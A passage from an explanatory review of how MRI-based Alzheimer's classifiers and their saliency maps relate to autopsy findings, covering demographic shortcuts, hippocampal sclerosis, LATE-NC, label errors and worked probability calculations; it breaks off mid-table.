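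*Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Alzheimer's classifiers use demographic shortcuts. Networks could identify a person's sex from a brain scan with high accuracy in three data sets, and could also largely distinguish Black from White participants. The researchers then trained Alzheimer's classifiers on ADNI scans in which sex and diagnosis were linked, and tested them on scans in which the link was reversed. These classifiers performed significantly worse than networks trained and tested on similar proportions, which is good evidence that they had used sex as a cue. The drop was smaller when race was linked to diagnosis, but the researchers could not make that imbalance as large because few participants were Black.

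The shortcut was not obvious from the Grad-CAM maps. Achara and colleagues at first had difficulty finding common patterns in them, so they ranked the brain regions by their average values on the maps. They subtracted the unbiased classifier's ranks from those of the biased classifier and, separately, from those of the network that recognised sex. The correlation between the two sets of differences ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. However, both sets were calculated using the unbiased classifier's ranks, so even three unrelated rankings would give a correlation of about 0.5. In a test that allowed for this overlap, only one of the two sex-biased training sets gave a significant result. The fall in performance is therefore better evidence of the shortcut than the maps are.

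Balancing the data does not remove every difference between groups. In *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023) selected equal numbers of women and men of similar age from ADNI. They made ten such selections, each with 126 patients and 306 controls, and trained 50 networks on different splits of the data.

| Measure | Women | Men |
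| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.6% | 79.1% |
| Patients recognised | 83.8% | 71.1% |
| Controls recognised | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| AUC | 0.950 | 0.862 |

The published significance tests treat the 50 networks as separate observations, although the networks shared many of the same people. There were about 63 patients of each sex, and a rough calculation that counts each person once puts the standard error of the 8.5-point gap at about four points. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

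The average LRP maps for men and women looked alike. Both highlighted the hippocampus, other parts of the temporal lobe and the area around the ventricles, with the regions in a similar order. Klingenberg and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference in accuracy when they looked at the maps. More detailed measurements showed that the relevance of each region varied 10 to 30% more among male patients than among female ones, but averaging hides this variation. A doctor who saw only the average maps would have no reason to trust the network less for men, although it missed 29% of male patients and 16% of female ones.

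The atlas could also mislabel the relevance in an individual's map. One man's ventricles were so enlarged that they extended into the area that the atlas labels as cingulate gyrus. His map showed unusually high relevance in that area, probably because the network had responded to the edge of the ventricle. The same mislabelling could occur where an enlarged temporal horn extends into the area that an atlas labels as hippocampus.

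Differences in dementia severity do not seem to explain the gap, because women and men scored similarly on two of three clinical scales, and the third suggested, if anything, slightly worse disease in men. Klingenberg and colleagues consider several other explanations. Men more often have a form of Alzheimer's disease that spares the hippocampus, and damage to blood vessels may have contributed to more of their dementia diagnoses. Healthy men may also tolerate more Alzheimer's pathology without symptoms, which would make them harder to distinguish from patients. Klingenberg and colleagues recommend measuring amyloid and tau to investigate these possible differences in the diseases behind the labels.

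## What autopsies show about hippocampal shrinkage

Pathologists can determine after death which diseases damaged a hippocampus. Several research groups have compared these findings with MRI scans taken either years before death or of the donated brain.

### Tangles, neurons and volume

There is good reason to expect Alzheimer's pathology to shrink the hippocampus, because tangles appear beside it in the first Braak stages and then spread through it. *Correlations between antemortem hippocampal volume and postmortem neuropathology in AD subjects* compared scans from 13 people, 10 with probable Alzheimer's disease and 3 without dementia, with their tissue at autopsy. Smaller hippocampi contained more tangles. *An Automated Technique for Measuring Hippocampal Volumes from MR Imaging Studies* (Gosche, Mortimer and colleagues, 2001) also reported a strong correlation between hippocampal volume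 and tangles, using postmortem scans of 56 participants in the Nun Study.

People with advanced disease may account for much of this relationship. *Association of quantitative histopathology measurements with antemortem medial temporal lobe cortical thickness* compared scans from 126 people with a computer-based measure of the tangles in their tissue. People with more tangles tended to have smaller volumes or thinner cortex in most parts of the medial temporal lobe, but this was probably mainly because of the 75 people at Braak stages V and VI. At earlier stages, the effects may be too fine for an ordinary scan to show. Salman, Tomé and colleagues (2026), in *50µm ex vivo MRI reveals distant layer-specific hippocampal atrophy*, studied 19 donated brains at Braak stages I and II. They report atrophy in individual layers of the hippocampus, but needed images about 20 times finer than a standard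 scan with 1 mm voxels to see it.

Volume is also an imperfect measure of how many neurons have died. For *Associations between Quantitative Neuronal Loss Measures and Postmortem MRI Atrophy Measures*, Yushkevich, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) used software to count neurons in tissue from 24 donors. More atrophied hippocampi had fewer and smaller neurons in CA1, the part of the hippocampus most prone to cell loss. But the remaining neurons were packed more tightly, which suggests that much of the lost volume was neuropil, the mesh of fibres and synapses between the cell bodies.

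The most useful figures come from Dawe, Bennett and colleagues (2011), in *Neuropathologic Correlates of Hippocampal Atrophy in the Elderly*. They scanned one brain hemisphere from each of 100 donors, who died at an average age of 88 after taking part in two long-term US studies of ageing. One person outlined every hippocampus by hand without knowing the diagnoses. A neuropathologist then examined the tissue without knowing the clinical history and found Alzheimer's pathology of at least intermediate severity in 49 donors.

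The hippocampus averaged 2.30 cubic centimetres in donors with a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease and 3.01 in those without cognitive impairment. If the volumes follow a Gaussian distribution, a randomly chosen donor with the diagnosis would have a smaller hippocampus than a randomly chosen donor without impairment about 84% of the time. The figure is about 69% when donors with Alzheimer's pathology are compared with those without it, where chance would be 50%. The clinical comparison is somewhat easier because it leaves out the 24 donors with mild cognitive impairment. Even so, hippocampal volume seems to follow the doctors' diagnosis more closely than the pathology it is meant to identify.

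Woodworth, Sheikh-Bahaei and colleagues (2022), in *Dementia is associated with medial temporal atrophy even after accounting for neuropathologies*, found the same tendency in scans that 129 people had undergone during life. They calculated how much of the variation in volume each variable explains that no other variable can:

unique share = R² with all variables − R² without this variable

Dementia status uniquely explained about 8% of the variation in medial temporal volumes, more than Alzheimer's pathology did. Only hippocampal sclerosis, a severe loss of hippocampal neurons with scarring, explained more (10% of the variation in hippocampal volume).

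This comparison favored dementia over pathology in two ways. Woodworth and colleagues took dementia status from the visit closest to the scan, whereas pathology was assessed at autopsy, on average three to four years later. Their main analysis also recorded each pathology only as present or absent, so dementia status may partly have reflected how severe the pathology was. The finding still matters for classifiers trained on clinical diagnoses, because hippocampal shrinkage can help them predict those diagnoses whatever disease caused it.

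### Hippocampal sclerosis and LATE-NC

In the sample that Dawe and colleagues studied, hippocampal sclerosis went with much greater shrinkage than Alzheimer's pathology did.

| Pathology | Donors | Hippocampal volume in cm³ (mean ± standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 47 | 2.94 ± 0.51 |
| Alzheimer's only | 40 | 2.59 ± 0.48 |
| Hippocampal sclerosis only | 4 | 1.87 ± 0.40 |
| Both | 9 | 1.85 ± 0.47 |

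Dawe and colleagues analysed both conditions together, adjusting for hemisphere size, age and other factors. Alzheimer's pathology was associated with a loss of 0.29 cubic centimetres and sclerosis with a loss of 0.73. The donors with sclerosis also had worse cognition, so their disease might have been more advanced. The researchers tested this by adjusting for cognitive scores and by including only the most severe Alzheimer's cases. The difference became smaller but did not disappear.

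The four donors with sclerosis alone resemble the patients of the invented memory clinic, whose hippocampi had shrunk without Alzheimer's disease. These donors had hippocampi 36% smaller than those of donors with neither condition, and they averaged 13 out of 30 on a standard test for dementia. *Relative neuron loss in hippocampal sclerosis of aging and Alzheimer's disease* (2018) also reports that cognitive impairment from sclerosis in old age resembles Alzheimer's dementia.

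Estimates of the prevalence of sclerosis vary. *Prevalence, laterality, and comorbidity of hippocampal sclerosis in an autopsy sample* (Zarow, Weiner and colleagues, 2012) reports it in 31 of 130 consecutive autopsies from a study of dementia and ageing. In more than half of these cases, it affected only one side of the brain. *Brief reviews* summarises a larger analysis by Nelson and colleagues, in which 106 of 1,110 autopsies showed sclerosis. Sclerosis became steadily more common with age, whereas severe Alzheimer's pathology became less common after 95.

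Nelson and colleagues also found abnormal deposits of the protein TDP-43 in about 90% of the sclerosis cases they tested for it. These deposits define limbic-predominant age-related TDP-43 encephalopathy neuropathological change (LATE-NC). About a third of people over 85 have LATE-NC, according to *TDP-43-proteinopathy at the crossroads of tauopathy* (Nasir and Delpirou Nouh, 2025). It starts in the amygdala (stage 1), then spreads to the hippocampus (stage 2) and the middle frontal gyrus (stage 3). It can cause a memory disorder that doctors cannot distinguish from Alzheimer's disease by its symptoms.

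LATE-NC and Alzheimer's pathology often occur together. *Hippocampal sclerosis, TDP‐43, and the duration of the symptoms of dementia* reports on 359 autopsied patients with Alzheimer's disease, of whom 37% had TDP-43 deposits without sclerosis, 3% had sclerosis without deposits and 14.5% had both. More than half therefore had TDP-43 deposits. If a model highlights the hippocampus in such a patient, an autopsy that confirms Alzheimer's disease does not show that Alzheimer's disease caused all the shrinkage, or even most of it.

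### How much volume goes with LATE-NC

In *Amygdalar and hippocampal volume loss in limbic-predominant age-related TDP-43 encephalopathy*, Wesseling, Calandri and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of LATE-NC from that of the other diseases. All 51 donors had Alzheimer's disease or a Lewy body disease such as Parkinson's, and 17 also had LATE-NC. After each donor died, the team scanned the brain inside the skull and performed the autopsy within 13 hours. This avoided both the distortion caused by chemical preservation and the usual gap of years between scan and autopsy, during which disease progresses. In tissue from the right hemisphere, the team measured tau, amyloid, TDP-43 and alpha-synuclein, the protein in Lewy bodies.

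The right hippocampus was 13% smaller in donors with LATE-NC, and 19% smaller after correction for the amounts of the other three proteins. The difference was 21% among the 27 donors with Alzheimer's disease. In the smaller group with Lewy body diseases, only the amygdala was significantly smaller.

These percentages are uncertain because the sample was small and the groups differed in age. Donors with LATE-NC died at an average age of 88, and the others at 75. Wesseling and colleagues tried to match the groups and did not adjust for age, because the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.056). But a 13-year gap can affect hippocampal volume even so. Assuming, as a round figure, that healthy hippocampi shrink by 1% a year at these ages, age alone would produce a difference of about 12%.

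Age is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since it should shrink both hippocampi, but the left one did not differ between the groups. Wesseling and colleagues suggest that LATE-NC may be asymmetric, and point out that they classified donors using tissue from the right side only.

Sclerosis could also have contributed to a one-sided difference. It was present in 6 of the 17 donors with LATE-NC and 1 of the other 34. In the data from Dawe and colleagues, sclerosis was associated with a loss of about a quarter of the hippocampus. If that holds here, the higher rate of sclerosis would lower the LATE-NC group's average volume by about 8%. If TDP-43 causes the sclerosis, as their frequent occurrence together suggests, this 8% is part of LATE-NC's effect and should not be subtracted from the 19%, but if the sclerosis has another cause, the 19% overstates that effect.

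Across all 51 donors, hippocampi with more TDP-43 were smaller, and TDP-43 predicted volume somewhat better than tau did. But among the 17 donors with LATE-NC, none of the four proteins predicted hippocampal volume. Seventeen people may be too few to detect the effect. Wesseling and colleagues also note that deposits can disappear when the neurons containing them die, so a badly damaged hippocampus may contain relatively few deposits.

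Scans taken during life gave a similar result. Five Alzheimer's patients with LATE-NC had hippocampi 18% smaller than those of 12 without it. But in the full sample, hippocampal volume only modestly distinguished donors with LATE-NC from those without it, with an AUC of 0.715. Amygdala volume did slightly better, at 0.777.

### Separating tau from TDP-43

Tau and TDP-43 may affect different parts of the medial temporal lobe. Salman, Goloubeva and colleagues (2025), in *Specific atrophy patterns distinguish tau and TDP‐43 pathology*, compared scans of 85 ADNI participants with their autopsy results, adjusting for age, sex, head size and the time between scan and death. TDP-43 correlated most strongly with the volume of the hippocampal head, the front of the hippocampus (−0.47). Tau tangles correlated most strongly with the thickness of the parahippocampal gyrus, the fold of cortex beneath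 the hippocampus (−0.41).

They then looked at people who had a substantial amount of only one of the two proteins:

| Group | Where there was atrophy |
| --- | --- |
| TDP-43 with few tangles (Braak stages 0–III) | Every medial temporal structure they measured except the parahippocampal cortex |
| Many tangles (Braak stages IV–VI) without TDP-43 | Hippocampal body, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal cortex |

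Repeated scans supported this division. The hippocampal head shrank faster in people with TDP-43, and the parahippocampal gyrus thinned faster in those at higher Braak stages. These results come from a conference abstract, and other work suggests the separation is incomplete. *Grant Report on PREDICT-ADFTD* describes an analysis of 42 people in which amyloid, tangles and TDP-43 were each associated with local shrinkage of the hippocampus, though in different patterns.

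If the division holds, the tissue around the hippocampus is more informative about the cause than the hippocampus alone. *Relative neuron loss in hippocampal sclerosis of aging and Alzheimer's disease* likewise suggests that comparing neuron loss in the hippocampus and the parahippocampal gyrus may help identify sclerosis in people who also have Alzheimer's pathology. A saliency map would need to be fine enough to separate these structures, which are only millimetres apart, and Grad-CAM maps are usually too coarse for that.

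### Tangles without amyloid, and vascular disease

Even tangles in the hippocampus are not enough to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. Many older people have them with few or no amyloid plaques, a condition called primary age-related tauopathy. This condition does not count as Alzheimer's disease under current research criteria, which require amyloid.

*Pathological drivers of neurodegeneration in suspected non-Alzheimer's disease pathophysiology* examined people without amyloid in two cohorts. In the University of Pennsylvania cohort, hippocampal volume correlated with tau (−0.40) and TDP-43 (−0.30). In the ADNI cohort, it did not correlate significantly with either, but only five participants had any TDP-43, so an effect of TDP-43 was unlikely to be detected. The Pennsylvania result suggests that tau can shrink the hippocampus without amyloid. A correlation between tau tangles and hippocampal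 volume therefore supports a role for tau but does not show that the people studied had Alzheimer's disease.

The evidence linking vascular disease to hippocampal shrinkage is weaker. Dawe and colleagues found no significant relationship between hippocampal volume and infarcts, areas of tissue that died from a loss of blood supply. Donors with several microscopic infarcts had hippocampi that were 0.43 cubic centimetres smaller, but there were only four such donors. Severe amyloid angiopathy, a build-up of amyloid in the walls of blood vessels, was associated with a similar reduction when the team analysed it alone, but the association was no longer significant once they accounted for Alzheimer's pathology and sclerosis. Since severe angiopathy was present in 68% of the donors with only Alzheimer's pathology and 2% of those with neither condition, the study could not clearly separate its effect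 from that of Alzheimer's disease. Woodworth and colleagues also found no significant link between infarcts or bleeds and medial temporal atrophy.

### Alzheimer's disease with a relatively spared hippocampus

The opposite mismatch also occurs, when a person has Alzheimer's disease but relatively little hippocampal damage. Whitwell, Dickson and colleagues (2012), in *Neuroimaging correlates of pathologically-defined atypical Alzheimer’s disease*, sorted 177 autopsied patients by how their tangles were distributed between the hippocampus and the cortex. All had been scanned during life and had Alzheimer's pathology at Braak stage IV or higher. The researchers excluded patients with hippocampal sclerosis.

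| | Hippocampal-sparing | Typical | Limbic-predominant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 19 | 125 | 33 |
| Median age at onset | 63 | 73 | 79 |
| Memory loss as the main early symptom | 42% | 78% | 94% |
| Median tangle count in hippocampal area CA1 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Median tangle count in the middle frontal cortex | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Median ratio of hippocampal to cortical volume | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.039 |

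The atrophy on the scans largely matched the distribution of tangles. Hippocampal-sparing patients had lost tissue mainly in the temporal and parietal cortex, and limbic-predominant patients mainly in the medial temporal lobe. This supports the view that tangles, or something that occurs with them, cause the atrophy. However, LATE-NC could have caused some of the hippocampal loss in the limbic-predominant group, since these patients were the oldest and Whitwell and colleagues adjusted for Lewy bodies and vascular disease but not for TDP-43.

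The ratio of hippocampal to cortical volume distinguished the three types best, but using it to classify one patient of each type would get all three right only 52% of the time, compared with 17% by guessing.

*Machine learning-enhanced non-amnestic Alzheimer's disease diagnosis from MRI and clinical features* used biomarkers or autopsies to confirm Alzheimer's disease in patients from ADNI and from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), which pools data from American research centres. Doctors' initial diagnoses had been right for more than 90% of the patients with typical memory loss, but among those without it, for 15 of 29 at NACC and 30 of 87 in ADNI.

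In typical patients, the hippocampus differed significantly from that of healthy people, but in atypical patients it did not. It was also significantly smaller than normal in NACC patients whose cognitive impairment had a cause other than Alzheimer's disease. In ADNI, patients with such non-Alzheimer's impairment had more hippocampal atrophy than the atypical Alzheimer's patients. Between these two groups, a shrunken hippocampus would therefore be evidence against Alzheimer's disease.

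The definition of "atypical" limits this result. In both data sets, people counted as atypical if they scored above a cut-off on a single memory test, so the group may include people with ordinary Alzheimer's disease whose memory had not yet declined far. Their hippocampi would be larger because they were at an earlier stage, not because they had a different form of the disease.

### Whether atrophy subtypes reproduce

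Researchers have also looked for subtypes in MRI scans without using autopsies. An algorithm called SuStaIn expresses the volume of each brain region as a number of standard deviations below the average of healthy people. It then groups people by the order in which their regions seem to have become abnormal. Each person needs only one scan, because the algorithm infers the order from people at different stages. In ADNI, it had originally found three subtypes:

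- typical, starting in the hippocampus and amygdala
- cortical, starting in the cingulate, insula and nucleus accumbens
- subcortical, starting in deep structures such as the caudate and putamen

Prévot, Shand and Oxtoby (*How reproducible are data-driven subtypes of Alzheimer's disease atrophy?*, 2024) trained eight new models on scans from ADNI and two other collections. The typical subtype appeared in all eight, the cortical in six and the subcortical in three. When the researchers left out healthy controls, the subcortical subtype disappeared from every model that cross-validation favoured.

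This is good evidence for the typical pattern, though weaker than eight independent confirmations would be. Prévot and colleagues report a total of 5,444 individuals, summed over four overlapping cohorts. For example, they used the 931 people from one collection both alone and combined with ADNI.

A pattern can also reproduce well without being caused by a single disease. The researchers defined patients by a clinical rating of dementia rather than by amyloid or tau, and every subtype included some cognitively normal people. In one cohort, they made up 72% of the subcortical group. The typical pattern is also ambiguous because the amygdala and hippocampus are also the first regions that LATE-NC affects. People in the typical group were more likely to carry APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. But Nasir and Delpirou Nouh note that the variant also raises the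 risk of LATE-NC, so its presence doesn't show which disease produced the pattern.

### A calculation for an 85-year-old and a 65-year-old

The volumes that Dawe and colleagues measured allow a rough estimate of how much a small hippocampus raises the probability of Alzheimer's pathology. Suppose that "small" means less than 2.3 cubic centimetres, the average for donors with a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. If the volumes in each group follow a Gaussian distribution, the expected numbers among 100 such donors are:

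| Pathology | Donors | Expected below 2.3 cm³ | Expected below 1.9 cm³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 47 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Alzheimer's only | 40 | 10.9 | 3.0 |
| Hippocampal sclerosis only | 4 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Both | 9 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Total | 100 | 26.8 | 11.0 |

Of the 26.8 people with a small hippocampus, 10.9 + 7.5 = 18.4 have Alzheimer's pathology, which is 69%. Finding a small hippocampus in a person of about 85 from a similar population would therefore raise the probability of Alzheimer's pathology from 49% to 69%. The likelihood ratio is (18.4/49)/(8.4/51), or about 2.3.

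The same finding raises the probability of hippocampal sclerosis from 13% to 41%, a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. At this age, a small hippocampus is stronger evidence of sclerosis than of Alzheimer's disease, although Alzheimer's disease remains more likely because it is more common. If the hippocampus is smaller than 1.9 cubic centimetres, the probability of sclerosis rises to 64%, while that of Alzheimer's pathology is 72%, hardly higher than before.

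The calculation for a 65-year-old uses different inputs, most of them assumptions. It leaves out sclerosis, which is rare at that age. A hippocampus counts as small if its volume is in about the lowest 10% for healthy 65-year-olds. If Alzheimer's pathology shifts the volumes by as much, relative to their spread, as it did in the older donors, 27% of people with the pathology and 10% of people without it have a small hippocampus, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.6. The table assumes that the probability of Alzheimer's pathology before the scan is 15% for someone without symptoms and 60% for a patient at a memory clinic.

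| Person | Before the scan | Hippocampus small | Hippocampus not small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged about 85, like the donors | 49% | 69% | 42% |
| Aged 65, no symptoms (assumed 15%) | 15% | 31% | 13% |
| Aged 65, memory clinic (assumed 60%) | 60% | 80% | 55% |

The probability of Alzheimer's pathology after the scan depends heavily on the probability before it. For the 65-year-old without symptoms, a small hippocampus doubles that probability but leaves it below 50%. A normal-sized hippocampus is weak evidence against the disease in all three people.

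Alzheimer's spares the hippocampus in some patients, which makes the scan slightly less informative at age 65. If a quarter of the people with Alzheimer's pathology at the clinic had hippocampi like those of healthy people, a small hippocampus would raise the probability to 77% instead of 80%. Correcting for head size would probably make the scan more informative, because some of the variation in the donors' volumes reflected head size. The figures for sclerosis are the least certain, since they come from only 13 donors.

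### MRI atrophy in diagnostic criteria

Diagnostic criteria for Alzheimer's disease now give MRI atrophy a secondary role. One common scheme, ATN, classifies people separately by amyloid (A), tau (T) and neurodegeneration (N). Hippocampal volume can serve as the marker for N, as it does in *Exploring the ATN classification system using brain morphology*. A person with a shrunken hippocampus but normal amyloid and tau is A−T−N+, which is outside the Alzheimer's categories. Atrophy also cannot establish the disease under the 2024 criteria by Jack and colleagues.

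Clinics often don't follow the research criteria. According to *Machine learning-enhanced non-amnestic Alzheimer's disease diagnosis from MRI and clinical features*, most diagnoses in memory clinics are still based on cognitive tests and hippocampal atrophy, because amyloid and tau tests can be invasive. Many of the diagnostic labels used to train classifiers may therefore depend partly on hippocampal volume. A network that highlights the hippocampus could then be reproducing doctors' reasoning, including their mistakes.

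LATE now has clinical criteria, although no test can yet detect TDP-43 deposits in a living person. According to Nasir and Delpirou Nouh's summary, the patient must have mainly memory loss, with most other abilities intact. Hippocampal atrophy out of proportion to the patient's other findings supports the diagnosis, which doctors grade as possible or probable. They also need to test for Alzheimer's disease. If those tests are positive, the patient may have both diseases, and under the criteria doctors use PET scans of tau and glucose uptake to help judge whether Alzheimer's disease can account for the damage.

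## Model outputs compared directly with tau, amyloid and autopsy findings

Most classifiers learn to reproduce doctors' diagnoses. *Development and validation of an interpretable deep learning framework for Alzheimer's disease* (Qiu, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) shows that in ADNI these diagnoses closely follow scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking. A network trained on ADNI scans agreed with the diagnosis for 83% of the test participants, while a second model that used only age, sex and the test score agreed for 96%. The score was a key part of ADNI's study criteria, so the second model had mostly recovered the rule behind the labels.

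A faithful map of a network trained on diagnoses shows what separates the diagnosed groups. How closely those differences reflect plaques and tangles depends partly on how often the diagnoses are right.

### How often diagnosis and autopsy disagree

Qiu and colleagues cite a 2012 autopsy study by Beach and colleagues, in which doctors recognised Alzheimer's disease in 71 to 87% of the people who had it and correctly ruled it out in only 44 to 71% of those who did not. The ranges reflect stricter and looser definitions of the disease.

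*On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* compares doctors' diagnoses with autopsy findings in 1,920 people and groups the results by how severe the dementia was at the time. The table shows the autopsy findings for people diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease alone.

| Dementia at the visit | Diagnosed with Alzheimer's | Alzheimer's pathology, no Lewy body disease | Both | No Alzheimer's pathology |
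| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very mild | 621 | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| Mild | 996 | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| Moderate | 635 | 52% | 40% | 8% |
| Severe | 436 | 52% | 39% | 9% |

The paper counts people with both Alzheimer's and Lewy body disease as misdiagnosed, so it puts the share of correct diagnoses at only about half. For a classifier, an Alzheimer's label is wrong only if the patient has no Alzheimer's pathology. It is right for a patient with both diseases, though Lewy body disease may have caused some of the tissue loss. People in the third column may also have had LATE-NC or vascular disease, which the comparison did not consider.

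Doctors often miss Lewy body disease. *Towards optimizing the diagnosis of Lewy body dementia* (2025) covers 8,188 autopsies, of which 1,020 showed Lewy bodies in the neocortex. Doctors had given 47% of these people a main diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease without mentioning Lewy body dementia.

Research centres probably diagnose Alzheimer's disease more accurately than many other places. *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil* reports on 287 people with dementia, 128 of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease alone. At autopsy, 56 of the 128 (44%) had no Alzheimer's pathology. Half of these had vascular disease, and 14 had normal brains.

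Even a small share of wrong labels can have a large effect on the hippocampus. In the brains that Dawe and colleagues measured, Alzheimer's pathology alone went with a hippocampus 0.35 cubic centimetres smaller than normal, and hippocampal sclerosis alone with one 1.07 smaller. Suppose that 12% of a patient group has only sclerosis and the rest has only Alzheimer's disease. The average difference from healthy controls is then

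0.88 × 0.35 + 0.12 × 1.07 = 0.31 + 0.13 = 0.44 cubic centimetres

The misdiagnosed 12% account for 29% of it. This is close to a worst case, since most misdiagnosed patients have diseases that damage the hippocampus less. Errors among the controls have the opposite effect, because some healthy volunteers have plaques and tangles without symptoms, which makes the groups more alike.

### Training on autopsy diagnoses

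The obvious remedy is to train on patients whose disease a pathologist has confirmed. In an early study, *Automatic classification of MR scans in Alzheimer's disease*, Klöppel, Stonnington and colleagues (2008) trained linear SVMs on grey-matter images from such patients and from cognitively normal older people. The SVMs classified up to 96% of the patients correctly, and a model trained at one centre also worked on scans from another.

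Confirmed labels rule out patients who had no Alzheimer's disease, but not patients who also had a second disease, and the study predates the first criteria for LATE-NC by eleven years. The patients also differed from the controls in both pathology and dementia. A second experiment avoided that problem by comparing confirmed Alzheimer's disease with confirmed frontotemporal degeneration, a group of diseases that also cause dementia. The SVM classified 89% of these patients correctly. This is better evidence that a scan contains information about the type of disease, though it tests the classification and not the coefficient map.

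Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies*, trained models to predict six autopsy findings separately. They used scans taken of 950 people during life. One model used only age, sex, clinical diagnosis, APOE gene variants and the time between scan and death. The second was a network that used only the scan, and the third combined both. The table gives their balanced accuracy, where 0.50 is chance.

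| Autopsy finding | No scan | Scan only | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amyloid plaques | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Tau tangles | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| TDP-43 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Hippocampal sclerosis | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Amyloid angiopathy | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Lewy bodies | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that adding MRI consistently improved the prediction of amyloid, tau and angiopathy, but these figures show no improvement for angiopathy. The test set had only about 110 people, so differences of a few points mean little. The models that used the time between scan and death also had information that no doctor would have about a living patient.

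The model without a scan did as well on TDP-43 as the network that used only the scan. TDP-43 deposits become more common with age, and networks can estimate age from a scan, so the network may have learned mainly to recognise old brains. A group comparison that adjusted for age and diagnosis found no significant difference in grey matter between people with and without TDP-43.

The team applied six saliency methods to the scan-only network, and the resulting maps often disagreed. For tau, SmoothGrad and LRP both highlighted the temporal lobes, where people with more tangles had also lost tissue. But several maps had strong signals in the brain stem, and SmoothGrad's maps were lopsided for every pathology, although these diseases don't generally affect one side more than the other. The maps for hippocampal sclerosis highlighted the hippocampus, among other regions, but this is not very reassuring,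 because the network could not reliably detect sclerosis (its balanced accuracy was 0.56). Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn against using such maps to locate pathology in an individual. They used the autopsies to test the network's predictions, but compared the saliency maps only with maps of tissue loss, and only by eye.

### Whole-brain scores

Vemuri and colleagues (2008) trained their model on clinical labels and then checked its scores against autopsies. They calculated a STAND score (short for Structural Abnormality Index) for each scan and compared it with the Braak stage of 101 people. Health Imaging's *Several studies show MRI is closing the distance on earlier Alzheimer diagnosis* reports that the strength of the association was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1.

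*Associations between structural neuroimaging markers and neuropathology of Alzheimer's Disease* (Frenzel, Teipel and Grabe, 2026) reports a similar test with 805 people. The score comes from a linear model that uses 169 measurements of brain volume and cortical thickness and was trained to distinguish ADNI patients from controls. The left and right hippocampus have the largest coefficients, followed by the left entorhinal cortex, the left amygdala and part of the left frontal cortex.

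The score had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the severity of Alzheimer's pathology. The correlation for medial temporal lobe volume alone was −0.28, negative because smaller volumes went with more pathology. After adjustment, people with a high score (roughly one standard deviation above the average) had 11 times the odds of more severe pathology compared with people with a low score (roughly one standard deviation below). The corresponding odds ratio for a small medial temporal lobe was 5. The MRI measures were generally more closely related to tau than to amyloid.

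This is strong evidence that a model trained on doctors' diagnoses can learn something about Alzheimer's pathology, but we can learn little from it about the coefficients. As in the earlier example with two correlated hippocampi, models with very different coefficients can give nearly the same scores, and those scores would correlate about equally with Braak stage. Alzheimer's damage spreads in a fairly regular order, so a network that measured only the ventricles could also track disease stage, whatever its saliency map highlighted.

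Models that predict the results of amyloid or tau PET scans have the same limitation. PET shows these proteins in living people, so there is no gap of several years between the scan and the pathology. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list several such models:

- Lew and colleagues (2023) combined MRI with clinical and genetic data and reached an AUC of 0.79 for amyloid, 0.73 for tau and 0.86 for neurodegeneration.
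- Ghazi and colleagues (2024) reached 0.84 for amyloid with MRI and demographic data.
- A different Wang and colleagues from the heatmap study (2025) predicted the amount of amyloid from blood tests and clinical data with an R² of 0.56. Adding brain imaging and the APOE gene together raised it only to about 0.62.

The first model did best on tissue damage, which MRI measures, and worst on tau. Wu and colleagues (2023) predicted amyloid and tau from the shape of the hippocampus alone, so any map of their model would have to highlight the hippocampus. Amyloid plaques appear first in the neocortex, however, so a region can help predict a protein that is mostly elsewhere.

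*A deep learning MRI approach outperforms other biomarkers of prodromal Alzheimer’s disease* relates one network score per person to the tau PET signal in separate brain regions in 296 people. This can show where tau tends to be high in people with high scores. To find out whether the network used those regions, researchers would need to compare its map with the PET scan, region by region.

### Maps compared with pathology by region

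Qiu and colleagues attempted a regional comparison with autopsies, using a map of disease probability rather than a saliency map. They cut 3,000 random cubes, 47 voxels on a side, from each training scan and trained a network to diagnose the person from one cube at a time. When they apply the network to a whole scan, it estimates the probability of Alzheimer's disease at each location from the surrounding cube.

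This makes the map easier to understand than most, because each value is a prediction. But each cube is about 104 cubic centimetres, some 30 times the volume of a hippocampus, so the value at the hippocampus also reflects the amygdala, the temporal horn and much of the temporal lobe. In training, every cube from a patient had the label "Alzheimer's", even if its tissue was undamaged. A high value means that tissue like this is typical of diagnosed patients, not that the network has detected tangles there.

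Eleven people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running community study in Massachusetts, had both a scan and an autopsy, and four of them had confirmed Alzheimer's disease. Pathologists graded the plaques and tangles in each region without knowing the clinical history. Higher probabilities on the map were associated with more amyloid and tau in the hippocampal formation, the amygdala, the temporal region and the middle frontal region.

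With 11 people, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could detect only strong relationships, and their true size is very uncertain. Correlating people within each region also has a more basic problem, which some invented numbers illustrate. Each cell gives the tangle grade first and the map's value second.

| Person | Hippocampus | Temporal cortex | Frontal cortex |
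| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2; 0.1 | 1; 0.2 | 0; 0.3 |
| B | 3; 0.4 | 2; 0.5 | 1; 0.6 |
| C | 4; 0.7 | 3; 0.8 | 2; 0.9 |

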